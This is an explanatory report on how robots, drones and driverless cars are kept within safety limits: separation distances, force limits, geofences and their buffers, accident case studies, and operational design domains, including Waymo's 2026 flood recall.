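Designers can reduce the risk of using a detection field too short for the robot's speed by comparing two independent speed measurements and choosing the longest field if they disagree or a signal is missing. Testers can place an object in the robot's path at each combination of speed and load, which also reveals fields assigned to the wrong speed. The field must be longer for a person walking towards the robot than for one standing still. ISO's 2024 revision added a way to calculate the distance for mobile machines when the direction of a person's approach is unknown.

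Robots in public places also meet children and objects that are rare in factories. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports on safety tests of service robots in Germany. A floor sweeper with a certified laser scanner detected the test objects, including a standard black cylinder, in time and stopped at the edge of a staircase. The testers checked only this behaviour and did not calculate how reliable the safety functions were.

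The same project tested a litter-collecting robot's camera with cloth-covered shapes representing a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole, and a chrome pipe 1.1 centimetres thick that represented the leg of a charcoal grill. The camera detected the objects in most trials but missed the pipe, which the authors consider difficult even for safety laser scanners. The camera was not safety-rated, and the robot relied instead on a bumper for collision protection, which reacts only after contact.

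### When contact is allowed

For some work, keeping a person and a robot apart is impractical. Power and force limiting allows a moving robot to touch a person as long as the contact does not cause injury. According to OSHA, the robot can be too light or slow to do harm, or safety functions can limit its speed, force and power, for example with torque sensors in its joints. Padding and rounded edges also help, but the robot must still avoid contact with sensitive areas such as the face and throat.

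The limits depend on the part of the body and on whether it can move away, as when a robot pushes an arm aside, or is trapped, as when a robot pins a hand against a table. The 2025 standard for robot cells covers both cases. It became a harmonised standard under EU machinery law in September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Hartmann and colleagues report that the standard lists limits for 29 body regions. The list is guidance, but the standard requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures.

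*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) expresses force limiting as a cap on the robot's speed. The calculation treats the body part as a spring with stiffness *k* and a maximum permitted force *F*. At that force, the spring has absorbed an energy of *F*² ÷ 2*k*. The energy of the collision is ½*μv*², where *v* is the robot's speed and *μ* combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part: 1/*μ* = 1/*m*<sub>r</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>h</sub>. Setting the two energies equal gives:

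*v* = *F* ÷ √(*μk*)

In an invented example, the force limit is 150 newtons and the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre. The robot has a moving mass of 10 kilograms and the forearm it hits has a mass of 2.5 kilograms. Their combined mass in the collision model is 2 kilograms, so the robot may move at up to about 0.47 metres per second. A trapped forearm cannot move away, so the robot's full 10 kilograms count and the cap falls to about 0.21 metres per second. This simple model leaves out the push from the motors after contact, which is one reason to measure real collisions.

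Measurements apply only to the speed and tool used in the test. In the litter robot's tests, the panel drove the robot into force-measuring devices at its normal target speed of 0.3 metres per second. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* reports that the robot went faster under remote control and that the impact then exceeded the acceptable force, which testing only the autonomous mode would have missed.

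A new tool can also make a force limit inadequate without any fault in the robot. A force of 100 newtons over 2 square centimetres produces a pressure of 50 newtons per square centimetre. If a technician fits a gripper whose edge touches only half a square centimetre, the same force produces 200 newtons per square centimetre. Joint torque sensors do not measure pressure, so the robot continues to pass its self-checks. IBF Solutions notes that pressure limits are particularly important for sharp-edged tools and workpieces.

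### Combining distance and force limits

Many cells combine both methods, so the robot runs fast while nobody is near and slows to a safe contact speed when someone approaches. Bricher and Müller tested this arrangement with a depth camera and four kinds of image-recognition software. In their test, a robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. To set the contact speeds, the researchers measured impacts at five speeds, with ten trials at each.

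The best method shortened the work cycle by more than 15 percent compared with a conventional laser scanner. The comparison involved one person and one task, and the authors describe the work as a feasibility study and say the system is not certified for safety use.

Its detection errors were large at longer range. The depth error was roughly 10 to 15 centimetres within 4 metres of the camera, depending on the method, but exceeded half a metre for some body parts at 6 metres. In certain poses, one method did not detect the person at all. A larger value of *Z* can allow for an error of known size, but no margin is enough when the software misses the person entirely. The robot would then keep its full speed, up to 1.6 metres per second in this test, and could hit the person far harder than the contact limits allow.

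Software that distinguishes people from machines adds another possible source of error. Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed a shorter separation distance for approaching vehicles than for people, and used thermal cameras to tell the two apart at up to 4 metres. Clothing, helmets and safety goggles weaken a person's heat signal. If the system mistakes a well-covered worker for a vehicle, it applies the shorter distance without detecting a fault.

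## How geofences and map zones confine drones and service robots

A factory arm's controller can calculate the tool's position from the joint angles because the arm's base stays in one place. A drone or delivery robot has no fixed base, so it has to estimate its position from satellite signals, cameras or laser scans, and a virtual boundary is only as accurate as that estimate.

### The steps of a geofence

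A drone's flight controller typically runs a short loop several times a second. It takes the latest position estimate, checks whether that point is inside the permitted area and height range, predicts how soon the drone would cross the boundary, and acts if too little time remains.

The simplest fence is a cylinder. *Geofence*, a page from the manual of the open-source autopilot PX4, describes one with a maximum radius and height around the drone's home position. The software only has to compare the drone's distance from home and its height with those two limits. Operators can also draw circles and polygons and set whether the drone must stay inside or outside each one. PX4 rejects any fence that does not contain the home position, which catches a fence drawn in the wrong town but not one drawn 20 metres too wide.

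Polygons need a different test. In ray casting, the software draws a line outward from the drone and counts how many edges it crosses. If the number is odd, the drone is inside. Another method adds up the angles an observer at the drone's position would turn through while watching a point travel once around the boundary. The total is a full turn if the drone is inside and zero if it is outside. Ray casting can miscount when the line passes exactly through a corner, so some systems run both methods.

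A drone's time to breach a geofence is its distance from the boundary divided by its speed towards it. A drone 60 metres away that flies straight at the boundary at 15 metres per second has 4 seconds. If it flies at 60 degrees from the direct line, it approaches the boundary at half that speed and has 8 seconds. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, working with NASA, developed an algorithm that limits a drone's velocity so that it cannot breach the geofence. Their calculations allow for uncertain positions and for sensors that update only at intervals, and they checked several of the formulas with proof software.

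Many geofences react only after a drone has crossed them. PX4's geofence works this way unless it uses prediction, which *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* describes as experimental. Depending on the settings, PX4 can do nothing, send a warning, hold the drone in place, fly it home, land it or end the flight. Ending the flight also has a separate switch that is off by default, so choosing that response may not be enough to make it work.

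### How wide the buffer has to be

A drone cannot stop on the spot, so the fence has to trigger some distance inside the real limit. If *e* is the position error, *v* the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration, then:

buffer = *e* + *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

The last two terms are the same stopping distance as for a robot arm. With a position error of 5 metres, a delay of 1 second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the buffer grows quickly with speed:

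| Speed | Position error | Travel during the delay | Braking | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 5 m | 2.5 m | 12.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 10 m | 25 m |
| 15 m/s | 5 m | 15 m | 22.5 m | 42.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m | 20 m | 40 m | 65 m |

If an operator sets the trigger line at the legal limit, a drone flying at 15 metres per second could end up more than 40 metres outside that limit.

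The fence's settings also add to the delay. PX4 lets operators choose how many consecutive readings outside the fence are needed before it reacts, so that a single stray reading doesn't send the drone home. If readings arrive five times a second and an operator requires ten, the fence can react about two seconds late. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel about 30 metres further in that time.

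German planning rules use nearly the same sum. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, a vendor's tool based on a guide from the German aviation authority, adds the satellite positioning error, the error in holding a position, the map error, the reaction distance and the braking distance. A multirotor drone brakes by tilting backwards, so the calculator derives the deceleration from the tilt angle *φ* as *g* × tan *φ*, where *g* is gravitational acceleration. A tilt of 27 degrees gives the 5 metres per second squared used above.

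dipul's *Volume planner instructions*, from Germany's official drone platform, put this margin outside the planned flight area, as a contingency volume. A ground risk buffer, where a crashing drone may land, lies beyond it. The reaction time in the planner is the pilot's, so it assumes that the pilot notices the problem. Operators may change the default values, and a change that could reduce safety produces a warning but does not stop the calculation.

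A geofence's height limit needs its own margin for error. A barometer infers height from air pressure, and near sea level a change of one hectopascal in the weather shifts the reading by about 8 metres. Errors can also come from the surface used as zero height. PX4 can measure a fence's height from mean sea level or from the smooth mathematical surface that satellite systems use. These surfaces are tens of metres apart in many places, so a ceiling entered against the wrong one can be too high by that much even when every sensor works.

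### When the position itself is wrong

A satellite receiver uses each signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite that sent it. It needs at least four satellites because it must solve for three coordinates and its own clock error. If a signal bounces off a building and travels 30 metres farther than the direct path, the receiver overestimates its distance from that satellite by 30 metres. In *SAFEGUARD*, a NASA paper on an independent geofence, Young, Dill and colleagues list such reflections along with weak signals and jamming, and conclude that satellite positioning alone cannot guarantee that a drone stays inside its area.

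Integrity checks are meant to detect a bad position before anything relies on it. With five or more satellites, the receiver has more measurements than it needs and can test whether they agree. With six, it can often identify and exclude the faulty one. Aviation receivers also calculate a limit that the true error should almost never exceed. If that limit exceeds what the buffer allows for, the position is not good enough for the fence, and the controller should slow or land the drone. Other checks compare the satellite position with data from accelerometers, a barometer or a camera.

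These checks work best when one measurement is wrong and the rest are right. Among tall buildings, several signals may be reflected at once and still give fairly consistent distances. An attacker can also transmit signals that imitate a whole set of satellites, with false distances that all agree.

A geofence checks only a drone's estimated position, so it does not detect that the drone has left the permitted area if the estimate still places it inside. The pilot's map and the flight log use the same estimate, so both also show the drone within its limits.

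The autopilot can cause the breach itself, because it steers to keep the drone's estimated position, rather than its real position, on the planned route. If a drone is hovering and its estimated position starts to drift east at 1 metre per second, the autopilot flies the drone west at the same speed to cancel the apparent movement. After a minute, the drone is 60 metres west of where it should be, but its symbol on the map has hardly moved.

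### The drone that climbed out of its fence

On 29 March 2025, an operator was flying a swarm of 540 small drones at Durham, in northern England. The flying area was about 50 metres across, with a sterile area extending 60 metres farther in every direction. *Uvify IFO* (2025), a short report that Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch based on the pilot's account, describes how one drone left its path and climbed to 196 metres, outside its geofence, where its motors cut automatically. The drone fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the sterile area. If the two areas were circles with the same centre, the hedge was about 135 metres from the middle of the swarm.

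The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vertical vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had led to false satellite position and height estimates. These estimates showed the drone descending, so the controller kept adding thrust, which drove the drone higher.

Vibration can do this because flight controllers usually combine satellite and pressure readings with data from accelerometers, which respond faster. Strong shaking can push an accelerometer beyond its range and leave a steady error in its average reading. Unless other sensors correct it, an error of 0.5 metres per second squared produces a false vertical speed of 5 metres per second and a false height change of 25 metres after ten seconds.

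The motor cut shows that some limit still worked. The AAIB report gives neither the fence's ceiling nor the measurement that triggered the cut, so it is unclear how late the cut came. But the operator asked the manufacturers for a fix to stop satellite positioning errors from taking a drone outside the fence, which suggests that the existing fence did not guard against such errors.

If a drone loses power above its height limit, it can land outside the horizontal safety area meant to protect people on the ground, because it keeps moving sideways for longer as it falls. Without air resistance, a drone that loses power at 100 metres while moving sideways at 10 metres per second lands 45 metres away. From 196 metres, it lands 63 metres away. Air resistance slows the fall, which gives the wind more time to carry the drone.

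Besides asking for the fix, the operator decided to inspect the motors on all its drones and to enlarge the sterile area until the other work was complete. Of these measures, only the larger area also helps if the next fault has a different cause. AAIB's *UVify IFO 1 and UVify IFO 2* (2023) records that two drones of the same type fell onto Horse Guards Parade during an earlier display in London but stayed within the safety zone. In Orlando in December 2024, some drones from a swarm of about 500 of this type fell among the spectators, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB report into Orlando drone accident finds multiple errors*.

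In *Geofence level of robustness*, a discussion among users of the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, one contributor writes that excessive vibration is the usual cause of fly-aways and expects a dedicated vibration check to land the drone within a few seconds. This is one user's experience, not a measured rate, but it suggests that it is useful to check whether the drone's position estimate is reliable, separately from checking whether it lies inside the fence.

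In a second British case, a drone's backup navigation depended on the module that failed. On 11 December 2025, an operator was testing a fixed-wing drone with a navigation module of its own design over Salisbury Plain, a military training area. AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) reports that the module became stuck soon after launch and the drone flew out of its geofence. The module also controlled the switch to alternative sources such as GPS, and the fault blocked that switch. The ground operator could not restore accurate navigation, checked that the drone was not over a populated area and ended the flight. The drone dived into the ground and was damaged beyond repair.

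Afterward, the operator built the switching logic into the flight control system and added a clear alert for the pilot when the position data look wrong. The crew in this case realised they had lost control, but the new alert should make a subtler error easier to notice.

### A fence with its own computer

A geofence usually runs on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot it is supposed to restrain, so a software crash can disable both. Safeguard, which Young and colleagues developed at NASA, is a separate device with a much simpler job than the autopilot. It checks the drone's position against stored boundaries and has two output lines, one for a warning and one to end the flight.

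Each region has three boundaries. The hard boundary is the real limit. The terminate boundary lies inside it at a distance *ε*, the farthest the drone could travel after Safeguard ends the flight. The warning boundary lies farther in, at a distance of *ε* multiplied by an adjustable factor greater than 1. If a drone flying at 8 metres per second and 30 metres above the ground lost power, it would travel about 20 metres horizontally before impact, ignoring air resistance. With a factor of 1.5, the warning would come about 30 metres from the hard boundary. Both distances change with the drone's speed during the flight.

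The warning line normally goes to the autopilot so that it can turn the drone back. The terminate line goes to a separate mechanism that cuts motor power or opens a parachute, so it still works if the autopilot does not respond. Safeguard runs both polygon tests described above, and its developers used proof software to verify the boundary calculations.

NASA tested Safeguard over a road on its Langley campus. In one flight, the drone headed for a forbidden junction at 8 metres per second. Safeguard issued a warning, and the drone braked and backed away. Two more approaches at lower speeds had the same result. In another flight, the researchers simulated an autopilot failure by having the drone ignore the warning. When it reached the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggered a landing, and the drone stayed out of the forbidden zone. In an earlier series, the drone repeatedly crossed a boundary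 while Safeguard only recorded its outputs, and the team found no false alarms or missed detections.

Those results support the boundary logic more than the complete system. Many flights ended with a controlled landing instead of a power cut, to spare the aircraft, and the team was still working on the effects of wind and on how different drones fall. If Safeguard and the autopilot both rely on satellites, the same reflected or jammed signals can mislead both, even though they run on separate computers. The prototype therefore also used a local network of ground transmitters, which works only where somebody has installed one.

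*AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a technical paper on drone approvals, describes a fly-away as a sequence of three events: the operator loses control, the drone does not crash inside its planned area or buffer, and the containment measures fail. For one of the lower risk classes, the paper assumes that operators lose control less than once in a hundred flight hours. If, for example, half of those drones stay in the air long enough to leave the buffer, and the geofence fails one time in ten, there would be less than one fly-away per 2,000 flight hours.

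Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the fence is no more likely to fail once control has been lost. At Durham, one corrupted estimate both caused the climb and gave the fence false data. If such shared faults made the fence fail in half the cases where control was lost, the example would give one fly-away in 400 hours. Independence is worthwhile because it makes a single fault less likely to disable both the controls and the fence.

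Cheaper autopilots can provide some of this protection. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes a second microcontroller that ends the flight if it loses contact with the main one. Separate triggers respond to a fence breach, loss of GPS, and excessive height measured by air pressure. A pressure-based height limit could detect a climb that a faulty satellite position hides. But ArduPilot also lets owners assign all fences to a single switch on the radio controller, and the low position turns them all off.

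### Why DJI replaced blocked zones with warnings

DJI, the Chinese drone maker, introduced geofencing in 2013 to keep its drones away from airports, prisons and government buildings. In many of these places, a drone would not fly until the company had unlocked the zone. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025 its US flight apps would replace the company's geofencing data with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The former no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the app alerts the pilot but does not stop the drone. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier.

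DJI mainly argues that the pilot, not the manufacturer, is responsible for flying legally. It also points out that the old zones delayed lawful work. A pilot could get instant official approval to fly near an airport but still have to wait for DJI staff to review an unlocking request, which was a particular problem for rescue services. Some of the old zones also enforced the wrong boundary because they did not match the FAA's map.

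DJI says the system was always educational and not a means of enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with its own account of pilots who could not take off without an unlocking licence. The company also reports no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the change there, but it published no figures with that statement.

Critics worry about pilots who do not know the rules or do not care. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) notes that a pilot can bypass the warning, and mentions an unauthorised DJI drone that had just collided with a firefighting aircraft. That collision happened near Los Angeles on 9 January, before the US change, so it shows that the old zones did not prevent every unauthorised flight.

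Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that DJI's policy chief argued that authorities can now enforce the rules using Remote ID, a broadcast signal that works like a number plate. Remote ID can help police find a pilot, but it doesn't stop the drone from entering restricted airspace. Removing the block may make little difference to deliberate offenders, who could already look for ways around it. The block was most useful against honest mistakes, and a warning will prevent many of those unless pilots dismiss it out of habit.

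Most of the law applies to the pilot. In the United States, small commercial drones must normally stay below 400 feet, and pilots need FAA authorisation to enter controlled airspace. DJI wrote in January 2025 that regulators had not chosen to require geofencing. EU product rules require many drones to have "geo-awareness", which means they load official zone data and alert the pilot to a possible breach, but the rules do not require the drone to prevent it. Operators of higher-risk flights in Europe must meet stricter requirements, including the ground risk buffer in the German planner.

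### Wires, drop sensors and zones on a map

Robots on the ground can sometimes sense a boundary directly. Many robot mowers work inside a loop of buried wire. The charging station sends a weak alternating current through the loop, and coils in the mower pick up its magnetic field. The field points the opposite way on the other side of the wire, so the mower can detect a crossing without a map. If a spade cuts the wire, the signal disappears and the mower stops with an error message, which is a safe, detected failure in the terms of the first section. Newer mowers replace the wire with a virtual boundary and satellite positioning. This saves digging, but the mower can again get its position wrong, especially under trees and beside walls.

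Cleaning robots use drop sensors to avoid falling down stairs. A small infrared lamp shines at the floor, and a receiver beside it measures the reflection. If the reflection disappears, the controller treats this as a drop. The sensor has to be far enough ahead of the wheels for the robot to stop in time. A robot that moves at 0.3 metres per second, reacts in 0.05 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 6 centimetres.

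A black carpet reflects so little light that the robot's sensors may register a drop and stop it from crossing. This is only a nuisance, but some owners respond by taping over the sensors. The tape reflects the light, so the controller receives a steady "floor" signal. The robot then cleans the carpet, but it can no longer detect stairs and may fall down them.

Keep-out zones need no extra hardware. Hospitals can use them to keep delivery robots out of treatment areas, and building managers can draw them around glass walls and descending stairs, which a horizontal laser scanner may miss.

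Each zone is defined on the robot's map, so enforcing it depends on the robot's estimate of its own position. An indoor robot usually estimates its position by counting wheel turns and matching laser scans to stored walls. The estimate can be wrong because wheels slip and long hospital corridors can look alike. Suppose a keep-out zone extends half a metre from the top of a staircase, and the planned route leaves another 10 centimetres between the robot's edge and the zone. If the robot is 80 centimetres closer to the stairs than it estimates, its edge is 20 centimetres over the first step while its position on the map is still outside the zone.

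Heading errors have the same effect over distance. A robot that drives 10 metres with a heading error of 5 degrees ends up about 87 centimetres to one side.

If only the planner enforces a zone, the robot can also cross the boundary when something else controls its movement. A person may steer it by remote control or push it aside, and on some robots a separate program handles sudden swerves around obstacles. A second check that compares the robot's current position with the zone and stops it at the boundary would close these gaps. This check would not help if the robot had the wrong location, because it would use the same false position. The robot would then need to detect the hazard or boundary directly, for example by using a drop sensor or sensing a magnetic strip in the floor. The floor sweeper in the German tests described earlier stopped at a staircase because it detected the edge,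 which does not require a map.

### Delivery robots on tracks and crossings

On the evening of 15 January 2026, a delivery robot owned by Coco Robotics stopped on a railway crossing in Miami, and a passenger train destroyed it. A witness in FOX Business' *SEE IT* (2026) estimates that the robot had stood there for about 15 minutes. A food courier had contacted the company to report the robot's location a few minutes before the train arrived. In a letter to the national accident investigators, Patronis (2026), a member of the US Congress, said nobody was hurt and asked whether they were studying autonomous vehicles at railway crossings.

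Coco attributed the robot's stop on the tracks to a rare hardware failure and said its robots crossed the same tracks several times a day, so the robot was where its operators allowed it to be. The failure did not stay hidden for long, because the robot was visibly stuck and the company says that people monitor its robots in real time. The weakness was that the boundary allowed robots onto tracks, where a stopped robot is in danger, without a quick enough way to remove one. The hazard was already known, since a freight train hit a stranded Starship delivery robot in Oregon in March 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 176*. A keep-out zone over the tracks would remove the hazard, but it would mean longer routes or no service on the other side.

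On 26 October 2026, a Starship robot in Tallinn broke a limit on when it could cross, rather than where it could go, by entering a pedestrian crossing on a red light. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that a bus driver braked hard, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured. The bus also hit the robot. The transport company said the robot had left the scene, while Starship said its data showed that the robot had been moved to a safe spot beside the road.

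Starship said the robot misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle lights, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. If so, the rule against crossing on red was sound, but a false reading led the robot to drive on as though it had permission. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This protects people at that crossing, but a similar advertisement beside another set of lights could still cause the same error.

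Some boundaries exist only as instructions to staff. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* quotes Coco as saying, after one of its robots crashed into a bus shelter, that no sensor had malfunctioned and that it had told its remote operators never to drive through shelters. The company also gave them more training. Such a rule works only if every operator remembers it while driving by video. Keep-out zones around mapped shelters could apply the rule automatically, but only if the software enforced them during remote driving and the robot's estimated position was accurate to within the width of a pavement.

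## How automated vehicles are confined to an operational design domain

A geofence depends on position alone, but a driverless car can also have to stop on a street where it is normally allowed to drive, because the street is flooded or the police have closed it. Its operational design domain (ODD) therefore has to cover conditions like these as well as location.

### What a domain contains

An operational design domain (ODD) is usually defined as in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, as the operating conditions for which a maker specifically designed a driving automation system. These can include the area, the weather, the time of day, and whether certain road features or kinds of traffic are present. A road that the system wasn't designed for is therefore outside the car's ODD, even if the car would cope with it.

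J3016 also sorts systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does the driving, but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, needs no human driver inside its ODD, and only a Level 5 system could drive wherever a person can. Under the standard, a system at Level 3 or above should prevent people from switching it on outside its ODD. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver judges whether the conditions are suitable.

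J3016 lets manufacturers describe their operating conditions however they like, which makes two ODDs hard to compare. PAS 1883, a British specification that BSI published in 2020, provides a common vocabulary. The international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, has much the same structure. Both divide the conditions into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|
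| Scenery | Zones, lanes, road surfaces, junctions, bridges, tunnels and roadworks | No roundabouts |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, smoke and dust, light, and connectivity | No driving in fog |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic and the vehicle's own motion | No faster than 60 km/h |

The connectivity category includes satellite positioning and data links, so a car can leave its ODD by losing a signal even when the road ahead is clear. Rain is classed under the environment, but a flooded road is classed under scenery, as a road surface condition. This makes sense because a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day.

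### Turning a domain into tests

"No heavy rain" is not yet a limit that a computer can enforce. It needs a quantity, a threshold and a source for the measurement. A hypothetical town shuttle might have the following ODD:

| Condition | Test | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Road | The lane is on the approved list | Map and estimated position |
| Speed limit | 50 km/h or less | Map |
| Rain | Less than 8 mm per hour, averaged over five minutes | Weather radar |
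| Visibility | At least 150 m | Cameras and laser scanners |
| Standing water | No deeper than 10 cm in the lane ahead | Estimate made on the vehicle |
| Data link | Last message from the operator less than 10 seconds old | Modem |
| Traffic | No police officer directing traffic within 100 m | Cameras |

The shuttle is inside its operational design domain only while all seven tests are true. If a value is missing, the safe choice is to treat that test as false. Otherwise, the shuttle treats a lost radar feed as dry weather, and the rain limit fails silently. The designers also need a rule for conditions they didn't list. If the shuttle is allowed to drive in any condition that isn't explicitly forbidden, it may drive through hail because hail wasn't on the list.

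If the shuttle service had a single rainfall limit of 8 millimetres per hour, rain hovering around that rate would stop and restart it every few minutes. A second, lower threshold prevents this. For example, the operator might withdraw the shuttle at 8 millimetres per hour and send it out again only after rainfall has stayed below 5 millimetres per hour for 20 minutes.

Water depth is the hardest value to obtain, because a camera records the water's surface and not the road beneath it. Depth matters because a car floats once it displaces its own weight in water. A 2.2-tonne car with an underside of 8 square metres floats when the water reaches 27.5 centimetres above its underside. With 15 centimetres of ground clearance, that is a depth of about 43 centimetres, assuming no water leaks in. A current can push the car sideways in shallower water, because the tyres lose grip as the water supports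 more of its weight.

Rainfall is a poor substitute for depth. Six hours of rain at 7.5 millimetres per hour would never break the shuttle's rain limit, but it adds up to 45 millimetres. Suppose it falls on a hectare of streets and roofs, and half of it runs into a dip of 500 square metres where leaves have blocked the drain:

0.045 m × 10,000 m² × 0.5 ÷ 500 m² = 0.45 m

The rain test is true throughout, and the dip now holds enough water to float the car.

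### The domain Waymo filed in California

Real ODDs are often much less exact. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), sent to California's utilities commission in January, sets out the ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The DMV approves the ODD, while the commission reviews the passenger safety plan.

The approved domain included freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours of the day, within mapped areas of northern and southern California. It also included "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The only weather it excluded was widespread snow or ice on the road, and it gave no figure for "widespread". It did not mention floods. A street under half a metre of water after a storm could be inside the domain, because Waymo had included all rain, or outside it, because most cars are not designed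 to drive through water that deep.

Waymo keeps its cars within a second, narrower set of limits, which it calls operating parameters. It may change these for some or all cars, for example at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather. Waymo states that if a car meets conditions outside these limits, the system is designed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. The filing gives no values for the parameters, so outsiders can check whether a car left the area on the public map, but not whether it broke one of Waymo's weather limits.

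The state can also narrow the domain. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026, after cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. The freeway entry in the January filing is therefore out of date. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets, which the order did not require.

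### Four layers of enforcement

An operator of driverless cars can enforce an ODD at four points, from when someone requests a ride to when the car reaches a hazard.

| Layer | What it does | Outside data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trips offered | Refuses rides to places outside the service area, or all rides during a pause | The operator's decisions and the requested addresses |
| Map | Keeps the route planner off excluded roads | Map updates |
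| Weather controls | Restrict roads or withdraw cars when the risk rises | Forecasts, official alerts and live weather reports |
| Checks on the vehicle | Detect a hazard ahead and make the car slow, turn away or stop | None for the detection itself, though the car may compare it with its map |

Refusing rides is the simplest measure, but cars also drive empty to pickups and depots. The car in the flood recall was empty, and so was the one that needed recovery in Atlanta a month later. Pausing bookings protects an empty car only if the operator also takes it off the road.

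The map layer works like a cleaning robot's keep-out zone, but it depends on updates. If a car misses the update that removes a flood-prone underpass, it keeps driving through it, and its own data shows no error unless the car checks that its map is current.

Weather controls act on a district forecast or on an alert that may cover a whole county. They can idle cars on dry streets or take effect too late. They also miss flooding not caused by weather. After the Atlanta floods, the city's main newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to a street flooded by a burst water main, and the company did not answer (AJC, 2026).

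Only the checks on the vehicle, which include runtime monitors, deal with the water in front of the car. Suppose a fleet would meet deep water 1,000 times a year without any restrictions, and the first three layers prevent 95 percent of those encounters, leaving 50. If the cars stop correctly 99 times in 100, a car drives into deep water about once every two years. If they stop only half the time, it happens 25 times a year.

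### The flood recall of 2026

On 20 April 2026, the empty Waymo car described earlier detected floodwater on a road in San Antonio, Texas, and slowed but still drove in. The water swept it into a creek, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered all fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems in cars that can drive without a person, and Waymo estimated that every one had the defect. Waymo owned all the cars, so it had no customers to notify or dealers to involve.

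Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in its recall report. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the defect to decision software that had no hard-stop condition for water in its path, but the recall report neither supports nor contradicts this. The software might instead have had such a rule and judged the water shallow enough to cross. The defect description applies only to higher-speed roads, which suggests that the road's speed affected the response, possibly because stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end crash. These explanations call for different repairs, so the missing cause makes it harder to judge whether a later fix is adequate.

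Waymo had applied the interim remedy (the weather controls and map changes described earlier) to its whole fleet on the day of the accident. In a statement that TTNews quotes, the company said it was also working on "additional software safeguards".

NHTSA noted in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had not supplied the final remedy, and required an amended report describing it.

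### Atlanta, a month later

More than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street and got stuck. Waymo told AJC that this was its only car in the city that needed recovery, and that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others.

Waymo monitors alerts from the National Weather Service, and its explanation was that the flooding began before the service had sent a flash flood advisory. Claims Journal gives the same order of events, and Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* adds that the car was stuck before any of Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect. This sequence is plausible for a sudden downpour, but these reports rely on Waymo's statements, and none gives the time of the stranding or of the first alert.

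A late alert cannot explain everything that happened that day. Rachael Knudsen, a video journalist at AJC, was riding home in another Waymo car, which got stuck three times. First, it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stayed there for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself. Finally, it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge and stopped in the water, and an agent had to reverse it again. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours.

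Before the second flood, a Waymo agent had already moved this car out of water. Regardless of what the Weather Service had sent, the company had evidence from its own vehicle that streets in the area were flooding, yet the trip continued. Stopping in response to bad conditions can also be dangerous, since the car entered the first flood while trying to pull over.

Knudsen's account also differs from the San Antonio case because she thought her car had not sensed the water ahead, whereas the car in Texas detected the water and slowed down. A passenger cannot observe what the sensors detect, but if she was right, a rule that makes the car stop for detected water would not have stopped hers.

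Waymo suspended its Atlanta service and, because of forecast storms, paused service in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Its San Antonio service had been closed since late April. AJC (2026) reports that rides in Atlanta resumed after a week.

The interim remedy was only meant to keep cars away from floods, and in Atlanta it did not do so in time. Some headlines instead treated the Atlanta flood as proof that a software patch had failed.

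### Waymo's account and Koopman's criticism

Waymo presents its cars' handling of floods as a gap that it found and is closing. It called the recall voluntary, and in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) it described "an area of improvement" specific to higher-speed roads. After Atlanta, it said that Weather Service alerts were only one of its inputs and that it would use the event to improve how its cars detect and avoid flash floods. It also points to its overall record, reporting fewer injury crashes in its California filing than its benchmarks for human drivers. If that comparison is sound, keeping the cars running may prevent more harm than floods cause, but an average over all driving does not show whether they should run in a rainstorm.

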